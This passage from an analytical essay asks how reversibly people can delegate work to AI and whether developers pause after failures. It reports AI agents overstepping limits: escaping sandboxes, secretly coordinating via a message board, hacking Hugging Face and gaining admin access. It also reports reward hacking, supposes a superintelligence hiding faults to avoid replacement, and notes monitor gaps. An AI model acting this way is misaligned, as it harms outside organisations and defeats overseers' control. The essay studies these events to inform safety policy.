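One of the few relevant studies comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist examines the large bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and the date of each examination then determined whether it was on or off. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared how well the doctors did without the AI in 795 examinations from the three months before it arrived and 648 from the three months after.

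The doctors had found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients before and found one in 22.4 per cent after, a fall of six percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth in relative terms. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. According to Fortune (2025), the result surprised Romańczyk, who suspects that the doctors had come to rely too much on the AI, as pilots have sometimes done with automation.

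AI may not be the only cause of the decline. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and did nearly twice as many examinations in the second period. The centres with the best detection rates at the start had the largest falls, so some of the decline may be a return to the average after an unusually good few months. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the decline.

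If the AI did cause it, the study bears on both *d* and *r*. The centres switched the AI off easily and the doctors carried on working, but the service was somewhat worse than before the AI was introduced. So *r* depends partly on how much people recover, not only on whether they can return to working without AI. Budzyń and colleagues did not test whether the doctors regained their skill after some months without AI, which a hospital would need to know before it could say how reversible its own decision to use AI was.

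The doctors' unaided detection rate fell even though they did almost half of their examinations in the second period without the AI. Radiologists who read only one scan in ten without help would get far less practice, so the procedure described above may need many more unaided cases than its advocates want to fund.

Before they had any AI, doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of patients. After it was introduced, they found them in 25.3 per cent with the AI on and 22.4 per cent with it off. Comparing only the last two figures would suggest that the AI helped, but would miss the decline from the original rate, which is why people should measure their own performance before they delegate anything. The difference between 28.4 and 25.3 per cent was not statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for other factors, so it doesn't show that the AI made the service worse.

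### Taking a model away from its users

People can become dependent on an AI without losing any skill. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users complained, some because they had built their work around the older model and others because they had grown attached to its manner. Within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers. The company retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only about 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day.

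OpenAI was technically able to withdraw the model at any time. It kept the model for another six months because customers wanted it and nobody had an urgent reason to switch it off. The case suggests that a company will hesitate to withdraw an AI that people like, but also that people's attachment can fade fairly quickly once something better is available. It is much weaker evidence of what a company would do if the popular model were dangerous.

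OpenAI also replaced GPT-4o with another AI, and people went back to doing hardly any of its work by hand. Replacing one AI with another is enough when only one model has the fault. If all the leading models share a fault, perhaps because developers train them in similar ways, people have to be able to manage without any of them, and the GPT-4o case provides no evidence about whether they could.

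### Work inside the AI companies

AI companies have delegated a great deal of their own work to AI. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

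The companies reported these figures about themselves, and the two shares of code come from different years and may not measure the same thing. Anthropic also used its own models to rate how much of the research Claude was leading. The share of code is a poor guide to who is in charge, because an engineer who decides what to build and rejects bad code can keep control while typing very little. The research figure is more informative, since leading research includes some of those decisions.

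None of the figures measures how well the companies could work without AI. A company could find out by having a few teams work without it for a month, and could then publish how much slower they were and what they could no longer do. If the engineers could still understand and repair the code Claude had written, *r* would be fairly high even at a share of 80 per cent, but if they couldn't, *r* might already be low. The trial would slow the company relative to its rivals, which may be why AI companies don't routinely report such trials.

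The speed of the change makes it hard to gather evidence before giving an AI more authority. The share of Anthropic's research led by AI grew more than 25-fold between February and August. A year-long trial of AI-led research begun in February would have been only half finished by then, and its results would have applied to a way of working that had already changed.

### Why superintelligence is a harder case

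Neither the Polish AI nor GPT-4o acted to keep itself in use, so *r* depended on people's skills, their habits, and what they were willing to give up. With a superintelligence, *r* would also depend on whether the AI let people take the work back. An AI with bad goals would have reason to hide its faults and make itself hard to replace, which would lower both *d* and *r*. Estimates of them based on AI that doesn't resist would then be far too high.

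The possible loss is also much larger. If an uncorrected fault in the earlier illustration caused a loss of 100,000 instead of 1,000, the pilot would be better than keeping the task only if *dr* were above about 0.992. Detection and reversal would each have to work more than 99 times in 100. Neither a study of 19 endoscopists nor a few years of ordinary experience with chatbots could establish reliability close to that. Many people would refuse to put a finite number on the loss from human extinction.

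A hospital can return to radiologists because radiologists were there before the AI. Much of what a superintelligence would do may have no earlier arrangement to return to. If it designed and ran a new kind of power grid, people would have to learn how the grid worked before taking it over. If it defended a country against attacks by other superintelligences, the country could not return to human defenders while those superintelligences remained.

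On the other hand, a cooperative superintelligence might make delegation easier to reverse than it is now. It could train people far better than existing courses do, explain its designs, and keep older systems running in case people wanted them back. The evidence of lost skill among today's doctors would then overstate how hard it is to take work back. But people would most need to take work back from an AI that only appeared to be cooperative, and they could not rely on that AI to help them.

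This gives people a reason to keep longest the tasks they would need in order to take anything back, even if AI does them better. These include checking what AIs are doing, controlling the means of shutting them down, and training the people who would have to replace them. People would lose something every year by keeping these tasks. The loss might be small while AI was only a little better than people at this work, but it would grow as the gap widened, and so would the temptation to hand over these tasks as well.

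## Whether developers and states can stop between steps

People can have an off switch, and staff who know how to use it, and still leave an AI running because stopping it would be expensive. Popper's method needs someone who will stop after a bad result, find out what went wrong and change course. Some critics of a piecemeal path think competition rules this out, because any developer who stops will fall behind the others. OpenAI provided some evidence about this in 2026, when it twice paused work on its most capable models after its own AI agents got around the restrictions it had placed on them.

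### Warnings that nobody put together

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in May agents began getting around restrictions while the company was training several research models it did not plan to release. Many of the training environments were set up so that agents could not reach the internet or contact one another, but agents found ways to do both. On 12 May one agent left a note for others in an internal store of software packages, and the store gradually became a message board. Later that month an internal team saw an agent using the board and noticed that agents had reached the internet.

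On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents using the message board to move through the network. The staff on call decided the evaluation could continue, as Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

A week later the agents were so active that the store stopped working. OpenAI's security team removed exposed passwords, closed one of the routes the agents had used and rebuilt the store, which happened to erase the agents' messages. But the people leading the response did not know about the message board, and they let the company's cybersecurity evaluations resume. By 8 July the agents had set up another board.

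So OpenAI had noticed the problem several times before its agents attacked anyone else, and had tried to fix it. The fix failed because the team only repaired a broken server. Nobody had recognized the underlying fault, which was that agents kept looking for ways around their restrictions.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The evaluations tested how well models could break into software. OpenAI ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have, to see what the models could do. Some of the tasks may have had no solution. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

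Agents that were stuck began looking for answers on other companies' systems. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Then they returned to OpenAI's own network and by 19 July had administrator access to one of its research clusters.

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI, whose agents were carrying it out. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on the 19th, and investigators connected the alert with Hugging Face on the 20th. Simon Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

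OpenAI says that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. At the time of the breach, it already had monitors of this kind, which read a model's written reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these evaluations. It has since improved them using what it learned from the incident, so the estimate is weak evidence of how well they would catch an unfamiliar kind of failure.

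### The first pause

OpenAI reacted quickly once it understood what had happened. It locked away the weights of the model mainly responsible and stopped using its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could run code or reach the internet. Each piece of work could resume once it met new security rules. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

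OpenAI's stop was partial. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, as Fortune noted in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), while the largest planned run stayed on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*.

The company did accept some lasting burdens. It estimates that its new monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors. In June, the staff on call could let an evaluation run after a serious alert unless they saw a reason to stop it. Now they are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is a good correction because it addresses a decision that went wrong and doesn't depend on anyone foreseeing the next failure in detail.

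OpenAI published its full explanation on 26 August. Most of the agents had already obtained the right answers by cheating, but they kept attacking Hugging Face for days because they believed a scoring program would check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the program did not check this, so the extra hacking could not have raised their scores.

The company also found that its training had probably encouraged the behaviour. In one training run, agents that finished a task by forbidden means sometimes received a high reward, and such probing became more common as the run went on. OpenAI has separately described a model that often kept trying to get outside its sandbox, its isolated working environment, when previous models would have stopped and gone back to the user. Training a model to be persistent in useful work but not about the wrong things is much harder than repairing a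 server, which a developer can do in a few days.

METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page study of the incident on the same day. Greenblatt's summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), reports that agents found a general way to cheat within four hours and then spent days working together to get the scorer to accept it. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. Those dates exclude the warnings of May and June, when staff could have prevented the attack, and most of the later intrusion into OpenAI's own network.

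A reader who commented on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* objected to such restrictive terms. The reader wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes in the United States, and suggested that the law should require this after sufficiently serious incidents. The comparison is apt because an airline can't choose which days of a crash investigation count.

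### The second pause

The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that on 20 September, about three weeks after the restart, an agent in a training run got past a filter and asked an outside chatbot a question. OpenAI stopped the run and then paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. The Associated Press linked this pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites, so OpenAI may have had more than one reason for it.

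OpenAI's pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During that time, OpenAI had teams of its own agents try to escape their sandboxes. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them get out, move between systems and reach the internet. The company repaired these flaws, cut training off from the live internet and resumed work on 1 October. It announced this on 23 October, which gave outsiders little chance to question the decision to resume beforehand.

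The same general failure therefore recurred after OpenAI thought it had dealt with it. The second case was milder, since the agent gained only limited internet access and OpenAI says it contained the incident. OpenAI also responded more thoroughly, testing its defences with its own agents, whereas in July it had rebuilt a server.

Outsiders still have to take much of this on trust. In October METR and Redwood reported several further weaknesses they had found during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions unmonitored. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By then the company had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity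 by its agents.

OpenAI also gave up its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests showed that the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). This is the clearest case of a developer correcting an error at the right point, because the company found the fault before customers had the model and accepted a commercial loss. But shelving a release only keeps a model from the public, so it would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which was carried out by a model never meant for the public.

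### Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic looked for similar problems in its own work and disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured evaluations, some dating back to April. One of the models had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, according to the Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post of 31 August, that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. In September it disclosed a fourth incident.

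Anthropic's case was slower in one respect, because months passed between the first of these evaluations and the disclosure. Meta also reported an incident, and METR had already documented dozens of others across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's own investigation. Developers now mostly seem to repeat one another's failures, but if they shared the results, each could learn from failures it had not yet had.

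### How much was correction and how much was luck

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their most valuable work without a court or regulator ordering them to. They published embarrassing explanations, and OpenAI's second incident did less damage than its first. All this counts against the view that competition makes any pause impossible.

The July incident was survivable because of how the agents behaved, not because the developers were vigilant. The agents were looking for answers to a test, and when they had administrator access to a company's servers, they used it to look for more answers. They wrote their plans in words that investigators could read. Some refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the others. Nobody had designed these behaviors as safeguards, and a more capable AI with worse aims might show none of them.

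OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", which seems fair. Yudkowsky and Soares would place this kind of failure in the period they call Before, when people can still study what went wrong. The incident doesn't make it any clearer how OpenAI would fare in the period they call After.

The length of the pauses also matters. OpenAI resumed once it had strengthened its security, which took days or weeks. It did not wait until it knew how to train models that don't try to escape. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, explains that the company relies heavily on sandboxes during research because it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. Containment is useful, but a developer who improves it after each incident without changing how the model tends to behave has corrected only part of the error. A full correction might need a pause of many months, which no leading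 developer has yet shown it would accept.

### What a developer loses by stopping

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once committed the company to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards. A new version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped this promise, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

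There is a reasonable argument for allowing pauses only when a developer has a clear lead. If the most careful developer stops and the others don't, the least careful ones end up in front, and the world may be no safer. But every developer in a close race can use the same argument, and none of them has a significant lead. The rule would then require no one to pause, however dangerous the work had become.

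Anthropic paused some work that summer, though no pledge obliged it to. This suggests that a company's judgement at the time may matter more than its written policy. Without a pledge, outsiders can't know in advance what would make the company stop, and they have no commitment to hold it to afterwards.

A government could remove much of the disadvantage by making every developer stop under the same conditions. President Trump has been unwilling to do this. In late September 2026 he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News. A few days later he and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord on what he prefers to call "super intelligence". The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a company can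 ignore an auditor's findings if it dislikes them. An auditor might still help, since an outsider who had seen the message board in May could have asked why the evaluations were continuing.

### When a pause is worth most

If pauses have drawbacks, developers need to know when to take them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) asks what timing would be best for people alive now. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because without superintelligence everyone alive today will eventually die. His models account for progress in safety, how much better life might become, and how much less people value benefits that come later. He finds that under many assumptions the best course is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before deploying it fully.

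A much simpler model than Bostrom's shows how this can happen. Suppose a developer has just built AGI, and deploying it immediately would carry a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone. If deployment goes well, nobody still alive will die of disease or old age. During each year of delay, 1 per cent of people die. Researchers studying the finished system learn a lot in the first year and less in each later year.

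| Length of pause | Chance of catastrophe | People who live to see deployment | People who survive, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 100% | 80.0% |
| One year | 10% | 99% | 89.1% |
| Two years | 7% | 98% | 91.1% |
| Three years | 6.5% | 97% | 90.7% |

With these invented numbers, a two-year pause is best. A third year would lower the risk by only half a percentage point, too little to offset the deaths during that year. Pausing before anyone has built AGI could be worse than not pausing. If researchers had no AGI to study and a year's work cut the risk only from 20 to 19.5 per cent, about 79.7 per cent of people would survive on average, compared with 80 per cent without a pause. Bostrom also warns that badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good. In this model, if less careful rivals caught up during a one-year pause and the risk stayed at 20 per cent, fewer people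 would survive than with no pause.

The answer depends heavily on whose lives count. In a note to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he left out the impersonal point of view, from which the main concern is reducing the risk to humanity's whole future. Someone who gave weight to all possible future generations would wait a third year to cut the risk by half a percentage point, and probably many more years after that.

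In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's conclusion accelerationism and finds it abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he is 65, so he doesn't see a fast schedule as a favour to people already alive. The surgery comparison also has a problem, because a patient can refuse an operation, while a company that deploys a superintelligence decides for everybody.

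The pause Bostrom considers best comes after developers have built AGI and before they deploy it fully, so the AI must be fairly safe to keep and study in the meantime. The July break-in at Hugging Face gives reason to doubt that it would be, because the agents responsible belonged to a model that was still undergoing internal tests. The pause would also come when the developer had the most to gain by continuing and its rivals were perhaps only months behind.

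### Agreements to slow down

Several people in the industry now want developers to slow down together. Employees wrote a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier", and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote an essay dated 12 September titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposes three steps: outside evaluators who work inside the companies, coordination within the industry on how fast to go, and cooperation between countries. This is much less than the worldwide halt that MIRI wants.

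Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said OpenAI would match it. Evaluators already inside a company could look at whatever seemed important, without waiting for an invitation to study one particular week. The second step is harder because a company that slows down by itself bears all the resulting losses, and an agreement between rivals to hold back their products may conflict with competition law. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied a few days later that the industry didn't need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns. Separate delays like this help, but each company still decides when its own delay has lasted long enough.

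OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments.

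For a training run, the main claim might be that the agents cannot do serious harm outside their sandbox. The developer would support this with evidence for smaller claims, for instance that the agents cannot reach the internet and that staff would notice in time if they did. The advantage is that work stops unless someone can make the argument. This also fits Popper's approach, because the developer has to write down what it expects before it sees the result.

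OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. For example, a safety case for the run that went wrong in September would presumably have cited the filter that the agent got past. The procedure also needs a reviewer who can refuse to let a run start. At OpenAI the reviews may go to an internal advisory group, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That is better than leaving the decision to the researchers who want to start the run, but everyone involved still belongs to the organisation that a delay would set back.

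### What the United States and China have agreed

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents and to begin a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in a speech that officials expected to compare methods of testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026).

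The two leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi urged the countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control. Trump said that superintelligence was almost entirely good but needed care, and that the United States would not allow "globalist" regulation to stifle it, according to *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* in the Brazilian magazine Veja. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep people involved in any major military operation, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He added that this would not affect the competition between the two countries. Reports of the meeting do not make clear whether officials held a formal session of the new dialogue or finished setting up the channel.

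These steps are real but small, and none obliges either country to stop anything. An agreement to keep a person in charge of military operations does not limit how fast companies may train new models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thought an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The channel could be useful sooner than a treaty. If runaway agents from one country got into the other's infrastructure, each government would need a quick way to say it had not ordered an attack.

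### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes how threats could restrain states that have no agreement to limit AI development. It argues that a state would probably sabotage a rival's AI project if the project was about to give that rival overwhelming power. The state might begin with covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, go as far as bombing data centres. If every state expects this, none has much to gain from racing ahead. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

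The idea is attractive because it works between governments that don't trust each other. It could also give a state a reason to stop between steps, since a sudden rush would invite an attack. But *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND, questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an obvious attack, while a saboteur has to strike first, based on an estimate of how close a rival has come. If AI improves gradually, there may be no obvious moment to act. A state that fears sabotage also has good reason to hide its work and spread it over many sites, which would make the estimates less accurate.

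Accidents would make such a standoff more dangerous. OpenAI took nine days to find out that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. If agents like these broke into a Chinese or American data centre while both governments were expecting sabotage, the victim might have to decide how to respond before anyone in the other country knew what had happened.
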